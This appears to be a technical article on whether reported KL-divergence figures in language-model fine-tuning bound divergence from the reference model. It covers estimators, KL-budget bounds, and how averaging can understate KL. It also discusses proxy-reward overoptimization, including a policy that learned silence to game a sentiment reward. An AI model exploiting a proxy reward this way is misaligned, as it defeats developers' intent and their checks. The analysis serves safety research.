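# Whether reported KL values in language model fine-tuning measure divergence from the reference model

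## What is KL from the reference, and what does a KL budget assume about it?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Developers who fine-tune language models often publish a KL figure alongside their benchmark scores to show how far training has moved the model from the version it started from. Some safety arguments treat this figure as a budget, on the assumption that limiting how far the model moves also limits the damage a flawed training signal can do. Whether that inference holds depends on which distributions were compared and how.

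A language model is a distribution over text. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines it as a distribution over all finite strings. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one), and repeats this for each later token until it produces a special end symbol. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end symbol, so the distribution also describes how long responses are.

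Fine-tuning changes these probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring system grades them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The policy, written π, is the model under training. The reference, written ref, is the fixed model from which divergence is measured, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The score is a proxy reward, which stands in for what the developers want and might come from a learned model of human preferences or a test suite. Any proxy scores some responses wrongly, and optimizing the score hard enough tends to shift probability onto those responses.

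The usual countermeasure is to charge the policy for its distance from the reference. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the objective that most alignment methods try to maximize as

average reward under π − β · KL(π‖ref)

where β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of each unit of divergence. This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference's probability for each response y, multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward, and rescales so that everything sums to one. A large β leaves the reference almost untouched. A small β piles probability onto the highest-scoring responses.

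### The definition, and why the order matters

For a single prompt, KL from the reference is

KL(π‖ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ref(y) )

with the sum running over every possible response y. The logarithm inside is the log-ratio of that response: positive if training made the response more likely, negative if training made it less likely. KL is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy itself writes. Individual log-ratios can be negative, but the average cannot, a textbook fact that *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) restates from Cover and Thomas. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

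KL is not symmetric, and the two orders differ greatly in exactly the cases that matter for safety. If the reference writes a response once in a million attempts, and the policy writes it half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference, then KL(π‖ref) is about 6.2 nats and KL(ref‖π) is about 0.69 nats. If the reference wrote that response once in a billion attempts instead, KL(π‖ref) would rise to about 9.7 nats, but KL(ref‖π) would stay at about 0.69 because it averages over the reference's responses, which almost never include this one.

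*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls KL(π‖ref) the "safety-conscious" order because an outcome that is very unlikely under the reference stays unlikely under any policy with a small KL(π‖ref), and an outcome that is impossible under the reference stays impossible as long as the divergence is finite. A small KL(π‖ref) limits new behavior much more tightly than it limits the loss of old behavior. A policy that simply stops giving half of the reference's responses, by probability, has a KL(π‖ref) of just 0.69 nats, while KL(ref‖π) is infinite.

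The names "forward" and "reverse" are not used consistently for the two orders of KL. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls KL(π‖ref) "forward". Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses "forward" for KL(ref‖π), and *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) calls the divergence with the policy in first place "reverse". Readers therefore can't tell which order a report means by "forward KL" unless it gives the formula.

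### From next tokens to whole responses

Nobody can list all the responses a model might give, but the sum has a structure that makes it more manageable. A response's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum of next-token log-ratios. Averaging that sum under the policy gives the chain rule:

KL(π‖ref) = Σ over positions t of the average, over prefixes written by π, of KL( π(next token | prefix) ‖ ref(next token | prefix) )

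A prefix here is the prompt plus everything written so far. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the full proof of the identity. The key step is that the log-ratio at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so the later tokens average out and leave an ordinary next-token KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states the same identity for responses of random length. The sequence-level KL, which is the divergence between the two distributions over whole responses, is therefore a sum over tokens, with no division by length.

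KL can be worked out by hand in a toy case where every response is two tokens long and each token is A or B. The reference gives A and B probability 0.5 each at both positions. The policy gives A probability 0.9 as the first token. For the second token, it gives A probability 0.8 after an A and 0.5 after a B, where it matches the reference.

| Response | ref | π | Log-ratio | π × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
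| AA | 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.058 | 0.7616 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0.18 | −0.329 | −0.0591 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.609 | −0.0805 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.609 | −0.0805 |

The last column sums to 0.5415 nats. The chain rule gives the same total token by token. At the first position, the next-token KL is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) = 0.3681. At the second position, it is 0.1927 after an A and zero after a B. The policy writes A first with probability 0.9, so the total is 0.3681 + 0.9 × 0.1927 = 0.5415.

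The weight of 0.9 is easy to get wrong. Someone who scored both models on text written by the reference would see an A first only half the time and would compute 0.3681 + 0.5 × 0.1927 = 0.464, about 14% too low. This also differs from KL(ref‖π), which is 0.622 here. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* points out that the chain rule always takes prefixes from the distribution in the first argument of the KL.

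### What a budget argument does with the number

A KL budget is an upper limit K on KL from the reference, together with a theorem that turns K into a limit on something people care about. One bound will serve as the model for such arguments. Let μ be the average reward under the reference, and suppose the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference with scale σ, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then any policy within K nats of the reference satisfies

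average reward under π − μ ≤ σ√(2K)

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof for normally distributed rewards and a reference policy whose choices are independent of those rewards. Mroueh states the general sub-Gaussian version. Both use the same three-step argument.

Start with any function f of the response, and build a new distribution q by multiplying each ref(y) by exp(f(y)) and rescaling. Writing out KL(π‖q) gives KL(π‖ref) − E_π[f] + log E_ref[exp(f)], where E_π and E_ref are averages under the policy and the reference. Since no KL is negative,

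E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖ref) + log E_ref[exp(f)]

Now choose f = t·(r − μ) for some positive number t. The formal definition of sub-Gaussian is that log E_ref[exp(t(r − μ))] is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. Substituting this, using K as the limit on the divergence, and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The inequality holds for every positive t, and its right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), so their sum is σ√(2K).

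The square root makes small budgets more generous than they look.

| K (nats) | Largest possible gain | Rarest reference behavior that π can show every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45σ | 9 in 10 |
| 1 | 1.4σ | 1 in 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.5σ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 20 | 6.3σ | 1 in 485 million |

The last column comes from a fact about conditioning. If a policy always shows some behavior and otherwise follows the reference, its KL from the reference is exactly log(1/p) nats, where p is how often the reference shows that behavior. At 0.1 nats the policy is still recognizably the reference. At 10 nats it can always do something the reference would do once in 22,000 responses. A hundredfold error in K is therefore the difference between a meaningful limit and hardly any limit.

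The bound is also attainable. If rewards under the reference are exactly normal, the solution of the penalized objective raises the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of K = σ²/(2β²) nats. This gain equals the bound, σ√(2K). *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) gets the same divergence from the bound by maximizing σ√(2K) − βK over K. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence is 50 nats, so a KL penalty in the objective does not mean that the divergence is small.

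The proof works for any function r of the response whose tails under the reference are light, and for safety the most useful choice is the proxy's error. Wahi takes the proxy reward minus the true reward, assumes that it stays within an interval of width M, and finds that the average overestimate can grow by at most M√(K/2) relative to the reference. (This is the same formula with σ = M/2.) This is an upper bound, and the actual overestimate also depends on which outputs gain probability. In a small example of Wahi's, three outputs are equally likely under the reference, and the proxy overrates one of them. A policy that raises this output's probability from 1/3 to 0.4 is only 0.013 nats from the reference, yet it has a larger overestimate than a policy at 0.280 nats that moves probability away from the overrated output.

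*Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses a KL budget of K to limit copyright risk. It tracks the next-token KL from a safe model during generation, allows K divided by the maximum length at each step, and carries unused allowance forward. The chain rule then guarantees that the whole response stays within K. *ARES* (2025), which trains models to adapt how long they reason, uses a square-root bound to argue that its KL loss is a valid "thinking budget" on reasoning length. Its training procedure tracks a moving-average estimate of KL, so the argument depends on how accurate that estimate is.

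Cohen and colleagues enforced their budget directly by designing a policy network whose divergence from the reference, the language model Mixtral, could not exceed a set total over a 256-token episode. The policy played a teacher in a chat, and its reward was the measured sentiment of the student's replies. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores a safe 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the reference also gave more silence a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. The 20-nat budget was correctly enforced and still allowed a policy that no one would want, as one would expect from the table above.

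The bound also assumes that the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference. If the reward has heavy tails instead, no positive KL budget limits the average reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the reference's reward exceeds any large t with probability 1/t². A policy that raises the chance of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ gains at least 10 in average reward at a KL of about 0.00015 nats. For tails only somewhat fatter than sub-Gaussian, Mroueh adds a term cK to the bound, where c measures the extra weight in the tail. If c equals σ, the ceiling at 10 nats rises from 4.5σ to 14.5σ.

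The evidence on real reward models is reassuring but limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama 7B chat model and found that the rewards were roughly normally distributed. The results on random strings of tokens were less clear. The issue mostly goes away when the reward is bounded by design, as with a pass-or-fail test, because a reward confined to an interval is always sub-Gaussian with σ at most half the interval's width.

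### What the proof needs from K

If the tails are light, the bound is proven for one particular K. A reported KL value can replace that K in the bound only if it meets five conditions.

1. It covers whole responses. The reward in the proof belongs to a complete response, so the divergence must be between distributions over complete responses. The two-token example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let the reward be 1 for AA and 0 for anything else, so that σ is at most 1/2. The policy's gain is 0.72 − 0.25 = 0.47, and the bound with K = 0.5415 allows 0.52. Dividing K by the two tokens gives 0.27 nats per token and a "bound" of 0.37, which the policy has already broken. Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to think in total KL and not in KL per token.

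2. It is KL(π‖ref), in that order. A version of the bound with KL(ref‖π) does exist, and Mroueh derives it, but σ is then the scale of the reward's tails under the policy. To use it, one would already have to know how rewards behave under the policy whose behavior is in doubt.

3. π is the policy that people actually sample from. A lower temperature (a setting that sharpens the next-token probabilities) or a sampler that discards unlikely tokens produces a different distribution over responses from the one the raw model defines. The gain occurs under whichever distribution writes the text, so K has to describe that one.

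4. There is one fixed reference, and μ and σ come from it too. KL does not behave like a distance on a map, where two short legs guarantee a short journey. Cohen and colleagues give a two-outcome example in which both a policy and a trusted demonstrator are close to the same base model, with KL measured from the base in each case, while the KL of the policy from the demonstrator is infinite. A small KL from some intermediate checkpoint therefore does not imply a small KL from the model before training.

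5. The prompts are the ones on which someone claims the limited gain. KL is defined prompt by prompt, and the usual budget, as in Aouad and colleagues, limits its average over a distribution of prompts. For the average gain over those same prompts this is enough, because the square root is concave: averaging σ√(2K) over prompts can never give more than the bound at the average K. For any other set of prompts it guarantees nothing. An average of 0.1 nats is compatible with zero on 99% of prompts and 10 nats on the remaining 1%, where the ceiling is 4.5σ.

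Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) provide a current example of the prompt condition in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They train a model with a safety instruction in its system prompt, then test it in plain chat without the instruction, because users of an open model may not include it. One of their comparison runs uses a KL penalty to the starting model. A KL computed with the instruction present describes the model's behavior only under that instruction. It doesn't limit how far the model has moved in plain chat, where they measure safety.

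When a figure fails one of these conditions, the bound is off by the square root of the error factor in K. A K that is too low by a factor of 100 gives a bound that is too low by a factor of 10. Overstating K is safer, since it only makes the bound looser than necessary.

Theorems about KL concern its exact value, but every KL value that a report gives as a measurement of a trained model is an estimate from samples, whichever definition the report uses. The sum that defines KL runs over every possible response. Amini and colleagues note that this set is infinite, and that exact computation is already hard for probabilistic models of text much simpler than neural networks. Limiting the length of responses doesn't make the sum feasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. Developers can compute the exact log-ratio of a given response, or the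 exact next-token KL after a given prefix, because that sum has only as many terms as the vocabulary. To estimate KL over whole responses, they sample some responses and average a function of their log-ratios. The simplest choice is the log-ratio itself (the estimator known as k1), and the alternatives include k2 and k3. A method that enforces a cap on the divergence, as Cohen's network does, can guarantee that it is below some value without measuring it.

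## How is KL estimated from samples, and how wrong can the estimate be?

The blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three functions that a developer can average over sampled responses to estimate KL. Practitioners still use the post's names for them, k1, k2 and k3.

All three estimators use the ratio r = ref(y)/π(y), where y is sampled from the policy π. The algebra is the same whether y is a whole response or a single token. The log-ratio, log(π(y)/ref(y)), is −log r.

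k1, the log-ratio itself, is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly the KL. It is also noisy, and because single log-ratios can be negative, the average over a small sample can be too.

k2 is half the square of the log-ratio, ½(log r)², so it cannot be negative. It is biased, but only slightly when the two distributions are close. The reason is that r averages exactly 1 under the policy: weighting ref(y)/π(y) by π(y) just adds up the reference's probabilities. Write L for the log-ratio, so that r = exp(−L), and expand the exponential, with E for the average under the policy:

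1 = E[r] = 1 − E[L] + E[L²]/2 − E[L³]/6 + …

Since E[L] is the KL, this rearranges to

KL = E[L²]/2 − E[L³]/6 + …

k2 keeps the first term and drops the rest. With log-ratios around 0.1 the cubes hardly matter, but with log-ratios around 1 they do.

k3 is k1 plus a correction that averages to zero. Because r averages 1, the expression −log r + λ(r − 1) is unbiased for any fixed number λ. The correction cancels some of the noise, since r is large exactly when −log r is very negative. (Statisticians call such a term a control variate.) The best λ depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, so Schulman simply set it to 1, which gives

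k3 = r − 1 − log r

The estimate r − 1 − log r is never negative, because log r is never greater than r − 1. Amini and colleagues add that the average of r is 1 only if the policy gives nonzero probability to everything the reference can write.

### Three policies, worked exactly

Suppose there are only two outcomes, A and B, and the reference gives each probability 0.5. The table compares the estimators for three policies. For k1 and k3, it shows only the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate, because their averages equal the KL in every row.

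| π(A), π(B) | KL | k1, standard deviation | k3, standard deviation | k2, average | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.00501 | 0.0998 | 0.00067 | 0.00500 | 0.99 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.659 | 0.674 | 0.285 | 0.49 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.637 | 0.457 | 4.47 | 0.307 | 0.09 |

For the first policy, k1 is 0.0953 when the sample is A and −0.1054 when it is B. Both values are about twenty times larger in magnitude than the KL of 0.005, which is what remains after they nearly cancel in the average. k3 is 0.0044 for A and 0.0058 for B, so a single sample gives roughly the right answer. The standard deviation of k3 is about 150 times smaller than that of k1, so matching its precision with k1 would take about 22,000 times as many samples.

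This advantage disappears for the second policy. k3 is 0.143 for A and 2.391 for B, and is slightly noisier than k1. k2 is 23% too low. For the third policy, k3 is 0.188 for A and 45.1 for B, which makes it about ten times as noisy as k1.

The last column shows why. The variance of −log r + λ(r − 1) is quadratic in λ, with k1 at λ = 0 and k3 at λ = 1, so k3 is less noisy than k1 only if the best λ is above one half. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance between −log r and r − 1 is minus the sum of KL(π‖ref) and KL(ref‖π), so the best λ is that sum divided by the variance of r. When the policy has nearly stopped generating text that the reference favors, r is occasionally very large. Its variance is then so high that the best λ is small, and λ = 1 corrects far too much.

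k2 can be biased in either direction. It was 25% too high in Schulman's test with two normal distributions at a KL of 0.5, and it is 23% too low for the second policy in the table. If the log-ratio is normally distributed and the true KL is K, k2 averages K + K²/2. This average is 0.25% too high when K is 0.005 nats, but when K is 10 nats, k2 averages 60 nats.

### Using the whole next-token distribution

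k1, k2 and k3 use only the probability of the token that the policy happened to write. To write that token, however, the policy had to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator of Amini and colleagues uses all of them:

1. Draw a response from the policy.
2. At each position, take the full next-token distributions of both models and compute the KL between them exactly.
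3. Add up these next-token KLs over the response, including the position where it ends.
4. Average the totals over all sampled responses.

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator is unbiased by the chain rule, and it cannot be negative because every next-token KL is at least zero. Its only randomness comes from which prefixes are sampled from the policy. In the two-token example of the previous section, where the true KL was 0.5415 nats, k1 has a standard deviation of 0.889. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator gives 0.561 nats if the first token is A and 0.368 if it is B, with a standard deviation of 0.058.

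The name comes from a theorem in statistics: replacing an unbiased estimator with its average given partial information cannot make it noisier. At a single position this applies directly. Amini and colleagues claimed the same guarantee for whole responses, but Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, show that it does not hold in general. (Two of them also co-wrote the earlier paper.)

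The Rao–Blackwellized estimator can have higher variance than k1. Suppose the reference writes A, BC and BD with probability 1/3 each, and the policy writes only A and BC, with probability 1/2 each. The log-ratio is log 1.5 = 0.405 for both of the policy's responses, so k1 equals the true KL on every sample. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator gives 0.059 for A and 0.752 for BC. In BC, the first token has a negative log-ratio and the second a positive one, and these partly cancel when k1 adds them. The original proof uses a separate, independent copy of the response for each position, so it doesn't account for this cancellation.

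### The film-review experiment

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The reference was GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews, and the policy was that reference model after further training on pairs of better and worse responses, which taught it to write positive reviews. They used the first two to eight tokens of 512 held-out reviews as prompts and drew 4,000 responses to each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimates, in nats, for different numbers of responses per prompt.

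| Estimator | 1 response | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Like k3, but with a fitted λ | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

These standard deviations are for an average over all 512 prompts. For one response to one prompt, they are about 23 (√512) times larger, or roughly 3.6 nats for k1, 2.5 for the Rao–Blackwellized estimator and 57 for k3. Fitting λ to the data reduced the noise only to the level of k1, so the correction term barely helped here.

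k3 was most unstable on neutral and negative prompts. The policy only occasionally answers these with a negative review, but the reference often does, so r is very large when the policy writes one.

The same team also used k1 and the Rao–Blackwellized estimator during training to compute the gradient of the KL penalty. Over five runs each, the k1 runs varied widely in reward and KL, while the Rao–Blackwellized runs consistently combined high reward with moderate KL. The team then trained 18 models with each estimator, using KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1, and examined the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on reward and KL together. The Rao–Blackwellized runs produced 76% of the models on the front and 95% of the front's models with a KL below 5 nats. This is good evidence for one small model on one task. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found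 no measurable gain from the Rao–Blackwellized estimator in a different training setup.

Re and colleagues measured how much the method helps on newer models. For responses of up to 256 tokens, the Rao–Blackwellized estimator had 86% of k1's variance on a GPT-2 film-review pair, 77% on a Tülu-3 pair and 32% on a Gemma-2 pair. For consecutive Gemma-2 checkpoints, which are very similar, its variance was only 6% to 11% of k1's, so k1 would need 9 to 17 times as many samples to match it. k1 was less noisy on some individual prompts, though: 1.5% of all 4,096 prompts, and 12.3% of the Tülu-3 prompts.

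The gain should be largest when the two models are close. Sampling individual tokens adds noise with a variance of about twice the KL, which exact next-token sums remove. The remaining noise arises because some responses pass through more divergent prefixes than others, and its variance grows roughly with the square of the KL. At small KL, exact sums therefore remove almost all of the noise.

For prompts where the Rao–Blackwellized estimate did worse than k1, Re and colleagues propose a weighted mix of the two, with the weight fitted to the data. On those prompts, the mix lowered the median variance from 113% of k1's to 97%.

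### Why k3 won a different test

Tang and Munos, in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, tested the same three functions and found k3 more accurate than k1. Their reference was a random distribution over 100 outcomes. They created the policy by adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reference's logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. Over 100 repetitions, k2 and k3 both had smaller errors than k1 at small sample sizes. At large sample sizes, k2's bias kept its error from shrinking further, while k3 remained more accurate than k1.

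The two results are compatible because the policies were at very different distances from the reference. Noise of that size puts the policy only about half a nat away, while the film-review policy was 6.76 nats away. If the log-ratio is normally distributed and the KL is K, the log-ratio's variance must be 2K (otherwise r would not average 1), and the variance of k3 is exp(2K) − 1 − 2K. k3 is therefore less noisy than k1 up to a KL of about 0.63 nats, and noisier above that.

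| KL (nats) | k1, standard deviation | k3, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 6.76 | 3.7 | about 860 |

The first two rows match what Schulman measured with normal distributions. In the third row, the value for k1 is very close to the 3.6 nats implied by the film-review data. The value for k3 is much larger than the 57 nats found in that data, probably because 4,000 responses per prompt rarely include the responses that contribute most to the variance.

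### Whole responses or single tokens

Amini and colleagues calculated r for whole responses. Training libraries usually compute the estimator separately for each token and add up the results, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025). For k1 this makes no difference, since the log of a product is the sum of the logs. For k3 both versions are unbiased, but the whole-response version is far noisier because its ratio multiplies hundreds of token ratios together, and the variance of that product grows exponentially with length.

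To see how much, we can consider responses in which each token is chosen independently, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 under the first policy above and 0.5 and 0.5 under the reference model.

| Tokens | KL (nats) | k1, standard deviation | k3 summed over tokens | k3 on the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.009 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.021 | 152 |

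At 1,000 tokens, k3 summed over tokens is about 150 times less noisy than k1, and k3 on the whole response is about 50 times noisier. (The Rao–Blackwellized estimator has no noise at all here, because the next-token KL is the same after every prefix.)

The film-review results for k1 and the Rao–Blackwellized estimator therefore apply directly to library figures, but the ±2.54 for k3 does not. k3 can still fail for the same reason, though. If the policy gives almost no probability to a token that the reference favors, k3 is as unstable at that position as it was for the third policy in the first table.

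Some methods work with whole sequences. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares the three functions in such a setting and recommends k2 as the only robust choice for training. That recommendation is partly about gradients, and k2 would still be a very inaccurate estimate of a whole-response KL of several nats.

### When the policy has abandoned something

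An unbiased estimator such as k3 can still be wrong on almost every sample. Suppose the reference assigns total probability m to a group of outcomes that the policy almost never produces. A typical sample then contains none of them. Over the outcomes it does contain, r averages about 1 − m instead of 1, so the correction term r − 1 contributes about −m instead of zero, and k3 comes out too low by up to m.

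k1 has no correction term and barely suffers, because outcomes that the policy almost never writes add almost nothing to the average log-ratio. It has a smaller blind spot of its own, for rare outcomes that the policy writes much more often than the reference. A sample of n responses will often miss an outcome that the policy writes less than once in n attempts, and this costs at most about L/n nats, where L is its log-ratio. With 1,000 responses and a log-ratio of 20, that is 0.02 nats.

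For whole responses, m cannot exceed 1, so the typical shortfall of k3 is at most one nat. The film-review experiment fits this limit, with estimates of 6.28 from k3 and 6.76 from k1. The difference, k3 minus k1, equals the average of r, minus one, so the sampled ratios averaged about 0.52. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability in computing r, but responses missing from the sample would cause a shortfall in the same direction and of a plausible size even if r were computed exactly.

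According to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015), estimating an average under one distribution with samples from another takes about exp(D) samples, where D is the KL of the first distribution from the second. Getting r to average 1 is a problem of this type, with the reference as the first distribution and the policy as the second, so k3 on whole responses needs about exp(KL(ref‖π)) samples. 4,000 samples are therefore enough for a KL(ref‖π) of up to about 8.3 nats, but KL(ref‖π) grows without limit when a policy abandons old behavior.

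When a library sums k3 over tokens, the limit of m applies at each position, and the shortfalls add up. For example, suppose that responses are 1,000 tokens long and that, at every position, the reference gives 1% of its probability to tokens that the policy has learned to avoid and now generates with probability one in a million. The two models otherwise agree. The true KL is 10.04 nats. A batch of 100 responses contains 100,000 tokens, and about 90% of batches contain none of the avoided tokens. In those batches, k1 gives 10.05 nats and k3 gives 0.05. In most of the others, a single avoided token, with r = 10,000, adds about 100 nats to the batch average of k3. k3 averages to the right value over many batches, but in nearly every batch it is wrong by a factor of roughly ten or more.

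Underestimating KL is the dangerous error for a budget argument. With K = 0.05, the bound from the previous section limits the gain in average reward to 0.32σ. With the true K, the limit is 4.5σ. Real policies will not avoid the same share of tokens at every position, so the example shows that an error this large is possible but not how large the error typically is. A developer can check for the problem by recording k1 and k3 on the same tokens. If k3 is lower by much more than the noise in k1 can explain, the sample has probably missed tokens that are likely under the reference. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator avoids the problem at the token level because its next-token sums include every token, whether or not the policy wrote it.

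### What exact sums cost, and cheaper versions

The estimator adds little arithmetic. Amini and colleagues point out that computing the exact next-token KL adds a number of operations proportional to the vocabulary size, while generating the token already requires a number proportional to the vocabulary size times the model's internal width. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, used the estimator to train a Norwegian model with 11 billion parameters and describe the overhead as negligible.

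Memory can be a bigger obstacle. If the code stores full distributions over a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, at four bytes per number, a single 1,000-token response takes up about half a gigabyte per model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) proposes a compromise called top-k KL. At each position, it computes the exact contribution of the k tokens to which the policy gives the highest probability. It then draws one token from the rest of the vocabulary and adds that token's log-ratio, multiplied by the total probability the policy gives to the rest. The resulting estimate is unbiased for any k. With k = 32, storage falls from 130,000 numbers per position to a few dozen.

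Zhang and Ba also tried leaving out the sampled token and keeping only the top-k part. With k = 32, their trained models scored almost the same on a set of question-answering tasks (42.2% against 42.3%), but the shortened version can still misstate the KL. If the policy gives the tokens outside the top k a total probability of 0.001 where the reference gives them 0.01, in the same proportions, leaving them out makes the KL estimate too high by 0.0023 nats per token, or 2.3 nats over 1,000 tokens. If the policy has instead moved probability toward rare tokens, the estimate is too low.

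Most published KL values probably don't come from these newer methods. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that open-source libraries generally still use plain sampling, and Shah and colleagues say k1 and k3 are the most common estimators.

Rounding also causes error, in exact sums as well as sampled estimates. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, shows that when two distributions are nearly equal, computing their log-probabilities separately and then subtracting can erase the difference. Computing k3 loses further precision because it subtracts log r from r − 1, and the two are nearly equal. For a log-ratio of 0.0001, the correct k3 is 0.000000005, which is less than the gap between neighboring 32-bit numbers close to 1. Amos recommends computing k3 from its series expansion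 in such cases. These errors matter most at the start of training and get worse at lower precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, they are far too small to affect a KL budget of several nats.

### Sample size and length

With n independent responses, the standard deviation of the average is the single-response value divided by √n. For k1 with a roughly normal log-ratio, this is √(2K/n) nats. The relative error is √(2/(Kn)), so small divergences are much harder to measure than large ones.

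| True KL (nats) | Responses needed for k1 to be within 10%, 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 77,000 |
| 0.1 | 7,700 |
| 1 | 770 |
| 10 | 77 |

When the true KL is 0.005 nats, an average of k1 over 100 samples is negative about 31% of the time. At 10 nats, a few hundred responses are enough, and because the bound depends on the square root of K, a 10% error in K changes the bound by only 5%. For large divergences, ordinary sampling noise in k1 therefore matters much less than the choice of estimator. This assumes that the responses are independent and no rare, extreme log-ratios dominate the average.

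If each token adds about the same amount of KL, a response four times as long has four times the KL but, with k1, only twice the error in nats, so the relative error is halved. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator removes the token-by-token noise but keeps the variation caused by differences in response length. If every token adds 0.01 nats and response lengths have a standard deviation of 500 tokens, the totals have a standard deviation of 5 nats, even though every next-token KL is exact.

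## Is the figure per token or per response, and what does length do to it?

The estimators in the previous section produce a value for every sampled token. Logs and papers usually show one KL value for a whole batch of responses, so developers have to average the token values. The three common ways of averaging can give results that differ by a factor of a thousand for the same tokens.

A batch might contain one response of 100 tokens whose next-token KLs add up to 10 nats, and another of 1,900 tokens whose next-token KLs add up to 19 nats.

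| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total: average the response totals | (10 + 19) / 2 | 14.5 nats per response |
| Mean of means: average each response's per-token mean | (10/100 + 19/1,900) / 2 | 0.055 nats per token |
| Pooled average: divide all nats by all tokens | 29 / 2,000 | 0.0145 nats per token |

Only the mean total estimates sequence-level KL, the K in a budget argument. With K = 14.5, the square-root bound allows a gain of 5.4σ. Mistakenly using 0.055 as K would lower that limit to 0.33σ, and using 0.0145 would lower it to 0.17σ.

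The pooled average is easy to repair. The mean length here is 1,000 tokens, and 0.0145 × 1,000 = 14.5. This works for any batch, because the number of tokens cancels out. The same multiplication fails for the mean of means, where it gives 55 nats, almost four times too many. The exact relationship is

mean total = mean length × mean of means + covariance of length and per-token mean

In the example, the longer response has the lower per-token mean, so the covariance is negative (−40.5) and leaving it out makes the result too high. If the rates were swapped, with 0.01 nats per token in the short response and 0.1 in the long one, the mean of means would still be 0.055, but the mean total would be 95.5 nats. A reader who has only the mean of means and the mean length can't tell these two batches apart.

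### What training libraries log

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The original formula, which Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation reproduces from the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. The KL penalty is inside both averages, so it is a mean of per-response means. TRL, the open-source training library that the documentation covers, now pools all tokens in its main formula because dividing by each response's length biases training toward certain lengths.

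TRL computes the KL value it logs in a separate calculation. In the April 2026 version of Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, each device (usually one graphics processor) computes k3 for every token in its share of the batch and averages over all those tokens. The code then averages these values across devices and across the small batches processed between two log entries, giving each value the same weight regardless of how many tokens it covers.

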